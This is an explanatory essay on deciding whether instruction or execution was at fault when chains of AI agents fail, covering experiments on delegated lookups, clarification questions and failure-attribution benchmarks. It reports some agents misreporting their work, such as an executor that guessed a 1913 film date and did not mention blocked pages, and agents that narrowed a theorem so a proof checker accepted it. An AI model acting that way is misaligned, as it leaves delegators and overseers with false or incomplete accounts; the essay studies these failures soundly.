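# When delegated work fails: deciding whether the instruction or its execution was at fault in chains of AI agents

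## How one agent hands work to another, and how a hand-off can fail

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or buying things. It works in a loop. The model writes out a step of reasoning, picks an action, reads the result and reasons again, until it judges the task finished or finds it cannot go on. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the foundation of current agents and notes that people now give them tasks ranging from travel planning to long research projects.

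Many AI agents delegate part of their work. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and writes instructions for other agents, which most manuals call sub-agents. A sub-agent may instruct others in turn. When the result is bad, someone has to decide whether the instruction or its execution was at fault. This problem is much older than software, and courts have had to settle it for brokers, builders, banks and pharmacists.

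A delegator gives an instruction, and a delegate receives it and acts. Either can be a person, a company or an AI agent. One hand-off from a delegator to a delegate is a hop, and two or more hops make a chain. In the older legal sense, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, called the principal. Calling software an agent does not make it one in that sense. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, models delegation on contract law and warns that chains get harder to track once a delegate may delegate further.

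A small invented chain of agents illustrates most of what can go wrong. Dana, who lives in London, tells her AI assistant, "Get me to Lisbon cheaply by Friday." The assistant, an orchestrator, keeps her calendar and looks for a hotel itself, but gives the flight to a travel agent's AI. That AI chooses a route and instructs a booking AI, which can issue tickets. After these three hand-offs, Dana has a ticket.

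### Why agents split work, and what the delegate sees

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers tend to get worse as leftovers from earlier steps fill the space. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, give this as one reason to delegate, since a sub-agent can do the bulky searching in a separate workspace and return a short summary. They also cite speed, because several sub-agents can work at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds specialisation in its guide *Building multi-agent systems*, because an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Dana's chain delegates because only the booking AI can get into the ticketing system.

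The overhead of splitting a task among agents can easily outweigh the benefit. Ding and colleagues judged that 77 of their 166 test tasks needed no sub-agent, and Anthropic estimates that several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one agent on an equivalent task. The practice has spread anyway. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sub-agents can by default create their own sub-agents, up to three layers deep. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the limit as a thousand copies in a single run.

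A delegate usually sees little of what the delegating agent has seen, which is important when assigning blame. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. It gets its own standing instructions, usually some project files, and a task message that the main agent writes. Anthropic's developer manual, *Subagents in the SDK*, explains that any file path, error message or decision the sub-agent needs therefore has to go into that message. Other products work the same way. "Subagents Know Nothing" is a heading in Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent.

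One exception is the fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Soldani points out that Claude Code now lets the main agent start forks on its own by default. But the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, recommends forking sparingly and warns that a fork does not replace a clear task prompt. Forks are also of little use between companies, since Dana's assistant could hardly send the travel agent her entire conversation history.

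### What an instruction should contain

The success of a hand-off therefore depends almost entirely on the message. In June 2025 Anthropic advised giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Its engineers had learned this from their own research system, where sub-agents with vague briefs duplicated each other's work or left gaps, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. Teaching slides from UT Austin turn the advice into a "four-field contract" and give an example in which a sub-agent must find out why a schedule file is out of date and return the cause, the line of code that proves it and one minimal fix. It must not edit anything, and it must stop after twelve minutes even if it has not found the cause. Soldani also asks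 for success criteria and a point at which the delegate should stop and report uncertainty, and says never to delegate "fix everything".

By those standards the travel agent's AI ought to receive something like this:

> Find one economy seat from any London airport to Lisbon, landing by 22:00 on Thursday 11 March, because the traveller has a meeting at 09:00 on Friday. The fare must be refundable and cost no more than £180, including one checked bag. Return the three cheapest options and do not pay. If nothing fits, stop and report which requirement could not be met.

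Hardly anyone talks to an assistant like that, and few people would use one that required it. The orchestrator has to turn "get me to Lisbon cheaply by Friday" into a proper brief, but it can only write down what it knows or thinks to ask. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty with a simulated business customer who first describes the job broadly and reveals the specifics only in answer to questions. Human experts who attempted the same jobs typically took more than twenty turns of clarification per attempt. If an agent asked Dana that many questions before booking a flight, delegating the task would save very little time.

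### Five sources of failure

Suppose Dana's meeting is on 12 March, but the assistant copies from the wrong calendar entry and writes "arrive by Friday 19 March". The instruction is clear but wrong, and the travel agent's AI carries it out exactly. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write instructions for other agents, describes a real case in which the model mixes up who owns which file, so the agent responsible for the plan gets orders about the solution and vice versa. A delegate may catch such a mistake if something else in the message conflicts with it. But because the instruction is unambiguous, a delegate with no other information has no reason to question it.

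An instruction is ambiguous if its words can have two or more meanings. "By Friday," for example, can mean before Friday begins or before Friday ends, and a flight that lands on Friday night meets only the second deadline.

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the delegate must decide in order to act. Dana did not mention a suitcase, or which of London's airports she could reach. This differs from ambiguity, where the words used have more than one meaning. *PerspectiveGap* reports sub-agents that receive a clean-looking prompt without the background they need to do the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the same fault in human organisations to experienced people who misjudge what a junior colleague knows. Some underspecification is unavoidable and even desirable, since settling every detail could take the delegator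 as much work as doing the job. It becomes a problem when the delegate has no sound basis for filling the gap.

A hand-off can also fail because the receiving agent departs from a clear instruction, as when the brief sets a limit of £180 and the booking AI buys a seat for £240. Such departures are usually easy to identify when the instruction is a price limit. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a team of AI agents was asked to prove a known theorem of quantum physics in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In the first round, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but true of a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the result because it checks the proof and not the choice of theorem. The agents arguably departed from a clear instruction, since the theorem was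 an established one and they proved something narrower. But the researchers had opened the project by asking for the theorem without naming any literature, so the request could also be called underspecified. The judgment depends on how much background knowledge one expects of the delegate, and people will differ about that.

Finally, facts and limits can get lost between agents. Early in the conversation, Dana said that her ticket must be refundable because the meeting might move. The assistant writes "refundable if possible" to the travel agent's AI, which writes "lowest fare" to the booking AI. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) catalogues ways that requirements weaken like this. An order to stop becomes a caveat, and a duty with a named owner becomes a check that someone downstream may or may not make. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, treat every message as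 a place where a requirement can disappear or change, and distinguish accidental loss from deliberate tampering. Summaries often cause accidental loss. Several groups measured the damage during 2026, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of it, in its own experiments, to summaries of summaries. A limit can also disappear inside a single agent when the system compresses a long conversation to save space. Zhu and colleagues stress that such errors are silent and that no one can undo them once the original text is gone.

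### How every hop can be reasonable and the result still wrong

The chain can also fail without a gross error by any agent. The assistant turns "by Friday" into "arriving no later than Friday 12 March". The travel agent's AI shortens this to "arrival on or before 12 March, lowest fare". The booking AI then buys a seat on a flight that costs £31 less than the Thursday evening one but lands at 23:35 on Friday, long after Dana's 9 a.m. meeting that day.

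This is clearly not what she wanted, but it is hard to say who misread what. Many people use "by Friday" to include Friday. The travel agent's AI passed on the deadline it received, and the booking AI followed it exactly.

A reading of an instruction is reasonable if a competent delegate, with the knowledge this delegate had or should have had, could honestly arrive at it. In a chain like Dana's, each delegate knows less than the one before. The assistant had the calendar, but the booking AI, two hops later, had only a date and a price preference, so a reading that would have been careless for the assistant was sensible for the booking AI.

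Rewriting an instruction makes matters worse because it hides ambiguity. The assistant chose one of two possible meanings and stated it clearly, so the next message carried no sign that there had been a choice, and agents later in the chain had no reason to ask. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern. Delegates have what management theorists call a zone of indifference, a range of instructions they carry out without scrutiny, and in a long chain, agents that merely route requests pass on small mismatches of intent. They propose building agents that notice when a request is ambiguous in its context and check with the delegator or a human. That would help with the assistant, but much less with the booking AI, because the instruction it received was no longer ambiguous.

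Whether a delegate should have asked for clarification depends partly on whether it could have seen the problem. Lawyers call an ambiguity patent if a competent reader would notice it on reading the instruction. "By Friday" is an example, at least for a reader who deals with arrival times. They call an ambiguity latent if it appears only when facts outside the instruction become known. Suppose Dana asks for a room at the Hotel Central, and Lisbon turns out to have two hotels of that name. Her instruction looks complete, and she may not know about the other hotel.

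When an ambiguity is patent, the delegate can see it in the instruction itself and needs some excuse for guessing. A latent ambiguity appears only when the instruction is checked against outside facts, so there may be nobody to criticise. This distinction is somewhat less clear for AI agents, because they can often find those facts with one search. If an agent told to book the Hotel Central looks it up and gets two results, it can see the ambiguity. If it then books the first result without mentioning the second, it has made a choice it could have reported.

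### Cause, fault and loss

"Whose fault was it?" runs three questions together: what caused the failure, who fell below a standard, and who should bear the loss.

Something caused a failure if changing it would have changed the outcome. Dana would have made her meeting if the assistant had written "before 09:00 on Friday", if she had mentioned the time herself, or if the travel agent's AI had asked. All three are true, so researchers who look for a single cause need a rule for choosing. One rule picks the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. An engineer can use this rule to find where a repair would have worked, but it doesn't show that anyone behaved badly.

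Deciding whether a party was at fault means comparing what it did with what a competent party in its position would have done. A party's action can contribute to a failure without being a fault. If the organiser moves the meeting to an earlier time after Dana's ticket is issued, the ticket gets her there late, though no one in the chain did anything wrong. A party can also be at fault without having caused the failure. If the booking AI ignores Dana's price limit and the airline then cancels every flight that week, the booking AI was at fault, but she missed the meeting because of the cancellations.

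Who pays for the useless ticket is a separate question from who made the mistake. The travel agent's terms may put the cost on the customer whatever happened further down the chain. An insurer might pay, or the travel agent might refund Dana to keep her business.

### What a basic record shows

Anyone who wants to answer these questions afterwards will start with the logs. A basic log records the instruction each agent received, the tools it used, what they returned, and its final message, usually with times and identifiers. Anthropic's developer kit, for instance, marks each message from inside a sub-agent with the identifier of the call that launched that sub-agent, so a reader can work out which agent instructed which. The user sees far less because, as Anthropic explains, only the sub-agent's final message goes back to the agent that launched it, and that agent may summarise the message.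 Dana might see only "Flight booked, arrives Friday".

In her case the record would show that the booking AI received "arrival on or before 12 March, lowest fare" and returned a 23:35 arrival. The record would be the same whether the booking AI took any hour on Friday to be acceptable, suspected that the hour mattered but chose by price without saying so, or never considered the hour. Only the second looks like a lapse, and inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether it happened.

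A restatement of the task, in which the delegate says before acting what it understands it has to do, would reveal more. A basic record contains one only if somebody asked for it, though designers of task logs and signed mandates are trying to capture more of what passed between the parties. Even a restatement has to reach someone who can spot the mistake. If the booking AI had replied "any arrival time on Friday is acceptable", the travel agent's AI would have had no reason to object, but the assistant would have, because it had the calendar open.

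## Searches sent after the wrong book: experiments on instructions between AI agents

The fault in a hand-off is easiest to locate when someone knows the right answer and has a record of the whole exchange. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) created these conditions at Ruhr University Bochum to test whether an AI agent with several facts to look up does better by searching for them itself or by giving each one to a sub-agent. Each task was a short list of questions with definite answers. An agent had to find the release years of five books, the ages at which people won a particular Nobel Prize, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products.

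The group ran the tasks in four ways. In the first, a model answered from memory. In the second, a single agent searched the web. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator that could not search had to split up the list and send each question to an executor, the paper's name for a sub-agent with web search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory when it judged that it knew the answer. The orchestrator and its executors ran on the same model, but an executor saw only the instruction it received, and the orchestrator saw only the executor's final answer.

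The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Some questions were about facts from well before the cutoffs, mostly from 2014 to 2019, and others were about facts from 2025 or 2026. A model can often recall when an older book came out, but it has to look up the date for a novel from 2026. The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly.

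| Arrangement | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation made no difference on average for older facts, but for recent ones it scored nine points lower than the single agent, although both used the same model and search tool. Results varied a lot around these averages. Qwen did better under forced delegation in six of its eight tests, while GPT-5's score fell from 0.89 to 0.35 on recent growth rates.

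All four models date from 2025, and today's best models are much stronger, so these error rates may well overstate how often such errors happen now. But newer models have not made delegation reliably useful. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on longer office tasks and found that delegation raised their costs and lowered their performance, though it helped most of the open models in the same test. That study compared whole systems, whereas the Bochum group also read the instructions that passed between the agents.

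### A song from 2015 and a film from 1913

*The Night We Met* is the title of both a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and a song by Lord Huron. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, had the title on its list and told an executor to find the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The executor answered 2015, which is the correct year for the song but not for the novel.

Between these two agents, the fault lay entirely in the instruction. It named a real song and the band that recorded it, and contained no sign of a mistake. If the novel had turned up in the search results, the executor would have been right to ignore it. A careful human researcher given the same instruction would also have answered 2015. The orchestrator was unlikely to discover its mistake afterwards, because it had asked about a song and received a plausible year for one.

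*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. This time GPT-5 told an executor to look for films or short films with exactly that title and give the year of the most notable one. The instruction was wrong again, but the executor now had good reason to suspect it, because evidence of the novel appeared in its search results three times. It still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that as its final answer.

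The executor's decision not to give the novel's year is defensible, because it was told to find a film and should not quietly substitute a book. Simply answering 2026 would have scored a point in the experiment but left the orchestrator with a false belief about a film. This doesn't justify the executor's answer of 1913, however. A competent delegate would have reported that it could not establish a year for any such film and that a novel with exactly this title came out in 2026. The orchestrator, which had the original request, could then have corrected itself.

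So both agents were at fault over *The Calamity Club*. A correct instruction would probably have prevented the error, and so would an honest report from the executor. In the case of the song, only a better instruction would have helped. Despite this difference, the orchestrator's instruction is the decisive error in both cases, so benchmarks that label a single step at fault would tend to give the two failures the same label.

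The orchestrator was also a delegate, and the instruction it received was poor. The researchers' request read "Determine the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles. It did not say that the titles were books, and people speak of the "release" of a song or a film at least as readily as of a book. A reader who had never heard of the novel could honestly take "The Night We Met" for the song.

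That excuses the orchestrator for being unsure, but it is a weaker excuse for stating a guess as fact, which the executor had no way to detect. The orchestrator could see all five titles together, which is a clue to what kind of works they are, while an executor normally saw one. It could have sent the bare title or said that it did not know what kind of work this was. Its standing instructions may have encouraged it to present the guess as fact, since they told it to make each sub-problem "self-contained" and gave it no tool for asking the user questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy such agents, recommends instructing or training the sending agent to ask about such gaps rather than settle them silently.

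### How often the added details were wrong

Two examples could be flukes, so it matters how often this happens. Stojanovska and colleagues had another language model compare the first instruction about each book with the original request and identify anything the orchestrator had added, such as an author or the medium (book, film or song). They then checked whether the additions were true.

The details that orchestrators added were mostly correct for older books. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named the medium in 98% of its instructions about these books and was right 93% of the time. For the 2026 books, only 6% of the media GPT-5 named were correct, and none of those Claude named were. Every author that an orchestrator added for a 2026 book was also wrong, although GPT-5 added authors much less often for books it did not recognise.

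Filling gaps from memory is therefore a good habit that fails under particular conditions. One orchestrator helped its executor find the right book by adding that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley. But the wording of an instruction doesn't show whether a detail comes from solid knowledge or from a guess about an unfamiliar title, and the executor treats both the same way. A rule against adding anything would remove the useful details along with the false ones.

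Single agents made similar mistakes in their own searches. When Claude worked alone and added a medium to its first search for a 2026 book, the medium was wrong every time, yet Claude dated 90% of those books correctly. GPT-5 dated 91% of them correctly alone and 60% when forced to delegate. The likely explanation, which the researchers also give, is that a single agent sees both its own guess and the search results that contradict it, while delegation splits them between two agents.

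This remains an inference, because the group did not rerun the failed searches with corrected instructions. They also had only a hundred 2026 books. False details of this sort are unlikely to explain GPT-5's largest loss, which was on growth rates, because a topic like "Turkey's growth in 2025" leaves little room for errors such as confusing a book with a song.

### What the executors did not report

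Some of that loss probably came from web pages that would not open. In one case, the orchestrator told its executor to take a growth figure from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, so the executor could not read the page, but it did not tell the orchestrator. The orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Access refusals were common in every arrangement, affecting 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% and 52% for the delegated systems. These figures do not measure how many refusals went unreported, and the blocked questions may not have been equally hard in each arrangement. A single agent could also pool its searches and use more of them on a difficult country, whereas each executor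 had two searches and three page visits.

A human assistant who could not get into the archive would surely mention it, and the executor did not. Part of the blame belongs to whoever wrote its standing instructions, which told it when to use its tools and when not to, but did not mention reporting obstacles.

As a fix, the researchers told executors to report the address of any page they could not open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.73 to 0.64. The missing line in the standing instructions was therefore only part of the problem, since an orchestrator also has to make sensible use of what executors report.

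In one run, an executor correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator thought the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Both the instruction and its execution were sound, but the orchestrator rejected the work. This was rare, as orchestrators challenged correct answers in no more than 0.3% of cases, though they fairly often sent the same question out again after receiving a correct answer.

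### Three readings of "the semiconductor shortage"

The Bochum orchestrators often added too much. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the opposite fault, instructions with too little detail. In an early version of the system, the lead agent could give its sub-agents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

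The sub-agents are hard to criticise individually. "The semiconductor shortage" presupposes that there is only one, and a reader could take it to mean the 2021 shortage if they have history in mind, or a present one if they expect a current report. An especially careful sub-agent might have noticed the ambiguity and mentioned it, since a few searches would turn up more than one shortage.

The duplication is different because the two sub-agents could not have detected it, however careful they were. Each did sensible research. Only the lead agent knew how many sub-agents were working and what it had told each one, so only it could divide the subject between them. Anthropic treated the whole episode as a fault of instruction and based its advice on what a brief should contain on such cases.

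The company doesn't say how often this happened, so the episode shows only that such misreadings occur. Anthropic still favored delegation. On its internal research test, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, and did especially well on broad questions, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. These were much larger jobs than dating five books, which may be why Anthropic's results look so much better than those from Bochum. Anthropic's multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

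### Do delegates notice that something is missing?

None of these sub-agents asked what the delegator meant. A delegate that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it or guess. Courts sometimes expect a human agent who is given a plainly unclear order to ask for clarification, and several research groups have measured whether AI agents do.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took 500 real reports of software faults, each detailed enough for a programmer to act on. They had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each report as a vaguer summary, usually without the error messages and code that showed what was wrong. An AI agent then had to repair the software using the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to ask questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user who had filed the report and could answer only from the full text.

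Asking questions helped a great deal. When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1, a weaker model, recovered 54%. But without explicit encouragement, the models almost never asked anything, even when the summary left out most of what they needed.

The group then tested whether agents could tell the two kinds of report apart. Each agent received either a full report or a summary. Some were told only that they could ask questions if anything was unclear, and others that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed question means the agent had a summary and did not ask, and a needless question means it had the full report and asked anyway.

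| Model | Missed, when told it may ask | Needless, when told it may ask | Missed, when told asking is critical | Needless, when told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

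When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly every instruction, complete or not, so its questions were almost no help in identifying the incomplete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repaired software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so skill at a task is evidently separate from the ability to notice missing information in an instruction.

A delegator should therefore not assume that an instruction was clear because the delegate asked no questions. Many of these gaps were obvious, at least to a competent programmer, and most of the models still went ahead. Changing Claude Sonnet 3.5's standing instructions cut the share of incomplete reports it missed from 81% to 10%. If a delegate like that guesses when it should have asked, the company that configured it is partly at fault.

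These models are old by now, and the researchers counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns. A later paper from the company Scale AI, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and longer jobs. Its experiment began with tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, when they had all the details. Pu, Lee and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from each task and ran the agents on the result several times. If the agents always failed, the missing information was critical, and if they always succeeded, they had worked it out for themselves and the omission was harmless. This is a practical way to find out whether a delegate has a sound basis for filling a gap, which is very hard to judge from the wording alone.

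The final set had 285 incomplete tasks, 100 of which required the agent to combine various outside tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 in their complete form, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. With details missing, it solved 47%, and with a simulated user to question, it solved 78%. Missing limits or thresholds caused more failures than missing background context, since an agent can often work out which team a report is for but cannot deduce a budget that nobody mentioned. Without a user to question, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 37% of the tasks missing a limit or threshold, compared with 92% of a small group missing background context.

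Vague words may be worse than missing ones. When the researchers replaced a detail with an expression such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions, whereas when the detail was deleted completely, they sometimes noticed the gap. "The semiconductor shortage" is a similar expression because it sounds as if it identifies something specific.

The models asked questions more often in tool-based tasks than in programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user a question in 73% of its attempts at the tool-based tasks and 11% of its attempts at the programming tasks. The figures were 50% and zero for Gemini 3 Flash, and 97% and 81% for GPT-5.2.

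### The price of asking

GPT-5.2's persistent questioning helped on the programming tasks, raising its success rate from 69% to 91%, but it also asked many unnecessary questions. A language model that graded the exchanges found excessive questioning in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the tool-based tasks, each of GPT-5.2's questions improved results less than half as much as one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

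Pu and colleagues tested whether agents would consider how disruptive an interruption would be by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user. In one version, the user was a supervisor sitting beside it, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 39% without questions, and rose by about 26 points with the supervisor and 17 with the executive.

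Fewer than half the questions thus produced about two thirds of the benefit. Whether the other 142 were worth asking depends on what was at stake and how disruptive an interruption is, and the experiment measured neither. A rule that a delegate must ask whenever it is unsure would require all of them. That seems excessive for a refundable train ticket but is probably right for a large payment.

It also matters how well a delegate uses the resources it already has. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the software first and then ask only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder averaged about six once the researchers forced it to ask, but obtained a similar amount of information. Some of Qwen's questions were about details it could have read in the code, and a delegator might reasonably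 complain about those.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Asking Dana about her arrival time would be much more useful before her booking AI issued the ticket than afterwards. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the established benchmarks for long tasks do not vary when an agent gets clarification.

### When the delegator is also an AI

In both of these experiments, the agent put its questions to a language model playing a human user. This simulated user was unusually well placed to answer, because it was always available and had the complete task. An orchestrator in a real chain may have little more information than the delegate does. If the executor had asked GPT-5 whether it meant the song "The Night We Met", GPT-5 would quite possibly have said yes, since it had just named that song itself.

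In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing questions between agents. They first classified the errors in messages from 824 logs of multi-agent runs. In 29% a necessary detail was missing, and in 27% the agents used a name or reference inconsistently. In another 37% an agent passed on a wrong intermediate result, and in 7% an agent gave a job to another that was unsuited to it. Only the first two groups are clearly problems with how one agent briefed another. A delegate that passes on a wrong result has usually done its own part badly.

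They then added a module at every hand-off that checks whether the outgoing message needs clarifying and, if so, asks one of the agents a short question. They tested it on standard mathematics, general knowledge and programming benchmarks in four existing multi-agent systems. Average scores rose by a little over three points when the module used a small model trained for the purpose, and by about four and a half when it used GPT-5.

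The gains are modest, but the small model also added little time or expense. On one set of school mathematics problems, it increased running time by 8% and expense by about 5%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%. Training the module to ask questions sparingly was important. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty for frequent questions on a programming test, the system became slower and more expensive, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, apparently because it asked too many questions.

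A single question resolved about 82% of the cases with a missing detail, but only 58% of those with an inconsistent reference. This is roughly what one would expect, since an agent that left something out can usually supply it when asked, while an agent that confused two things may repeat the confusion in its answer. But the questions came from a separate module that watches for trouble, so the experiment doesn't show whether the receiving agent would have noticed any problem by itself. We would want to know that before blaming the receiving agent.

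Better forms and tools might make it easier for agents to notice problems in an instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an invented example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent can see that the boxes for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so it stops and asks the chatbot, which can go back to the contractor. *Drift-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with faulty instructions, gives them separate actions for requesting a missing detail, choosing between two meanings, and reporting an obstacle without proposing a way round it. The last of these would have suited the executor that was looking for a film called "The Calamity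 Club".

A form would have helped less with *The Night We Met*. If it had included a box for the kind of work, GPT-5 might have left it empty, and the executor would have known to search for any work with that title. But GPT-5 might equally have written "song", and the form would have looked complete.

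## Failed runs on which experts disagree: attempts to name the step at fault

When an orchestrator mistakes a novel for a song, anyone who knows the book can see where the run went wrong, but most failed runs are harder to diagnose. A team of agents may take a hundred steps, several of them mistaken, before it returns a wrong answer, and a developer who wants to fix the system has to work out which mistake caused it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been trying to get language models to do it.

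*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for the task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer practical questions that require looking things up. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, including an orchestrator. Three specialists in AI agents spent 84 hours reading the logs and naming one agent, one step and a reason for each failure.

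### The earliest decisive error

The specialists were looking for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Correcting an action leaves everything before it as it was, while the later steps adapt. In symbols, τ is the run, and Z(τ) is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Write τ(i,t) for the same run after correcting what agent i did at step t. Then:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

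Several pairs (i,t) in a run can have Δ(i,t) = 1, so Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest t.

That choice matters for hand-offs because an instruction always comes before its execution. If correcting either one would have saved the run, the label goes to the instruction. The label is therefore biased against delegators if it is used to judge who behaved badly.

Other papers define the step at fault differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the checker is at fault, because the run was still recoverable until then. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also considers failures that no single correction would have prevented, and picks the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. Two careful people can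 therefore agree about everything in a log and still blame different steps because they use different definitions.

The Who&When labels are also judgements about what would have happened, because nobody corrected the step and reran the system. Depending on the specialist and the type of system, the specialists were unsure about 17% to 26% of their labels, and when they voted on one another's doubtful cases, they disagreed 9% to 50% of the time. They then talked until everyone agreed, so the published benchmark has one correct answer for each failure, even where the specialists first disagreed.

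### How often models find the step

Zhang and colleagues first showed a model the whole log at once. The model identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, the best result of any method. Showing the log one step at a time was best for finding the exact step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Step accuracy fell almost to zero on runs of around a hundred steps.

Later methods do much better. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIEF, which identifies the earlier steps each step took information from, then traces the failure backwards. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) added a closer analysis of how errors spread and how agents get stuck in loops. Its system, EMFA, considers up to four candidate steps and assesses whether repairing each one would have made the run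 succeed. The table gives results on Who&When for judges that were not given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Hand-built system, agent | Hand-built system, step | Generated systems, agent | Generated systems, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
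| CHIEF (February 2026) | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA (October 2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

EMFA ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the main experiments of 2025, so its improvement over them comes from the method. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Even so, a method that names the wrong step in half to two thirds of cases can help investigators find steps worth inspecting, but it is too unreliable for deciding who should pay for a failure.

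Some of the remaining errors are probably due to the logs, because Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably locate the fault from such a log. They then built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures, complete inputs and systems that others can rerun. When they hid the inputs and the system description from a judge, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at naming the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% at naming the step. Missing inputs are especially a problem in disputes about instructions, since nobody can tell whether a delegate misread a message without seeing the message.

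### Sorting failures by type

A different approach is to classify the type of failure rather than identify the exact step. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its latest version covers 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks and has 14 types of failure in three groups, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). A language model did the labelling. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, which includes the specification of tasks and roles, 32.3% to coordination between agents, and 23.5% to verification.

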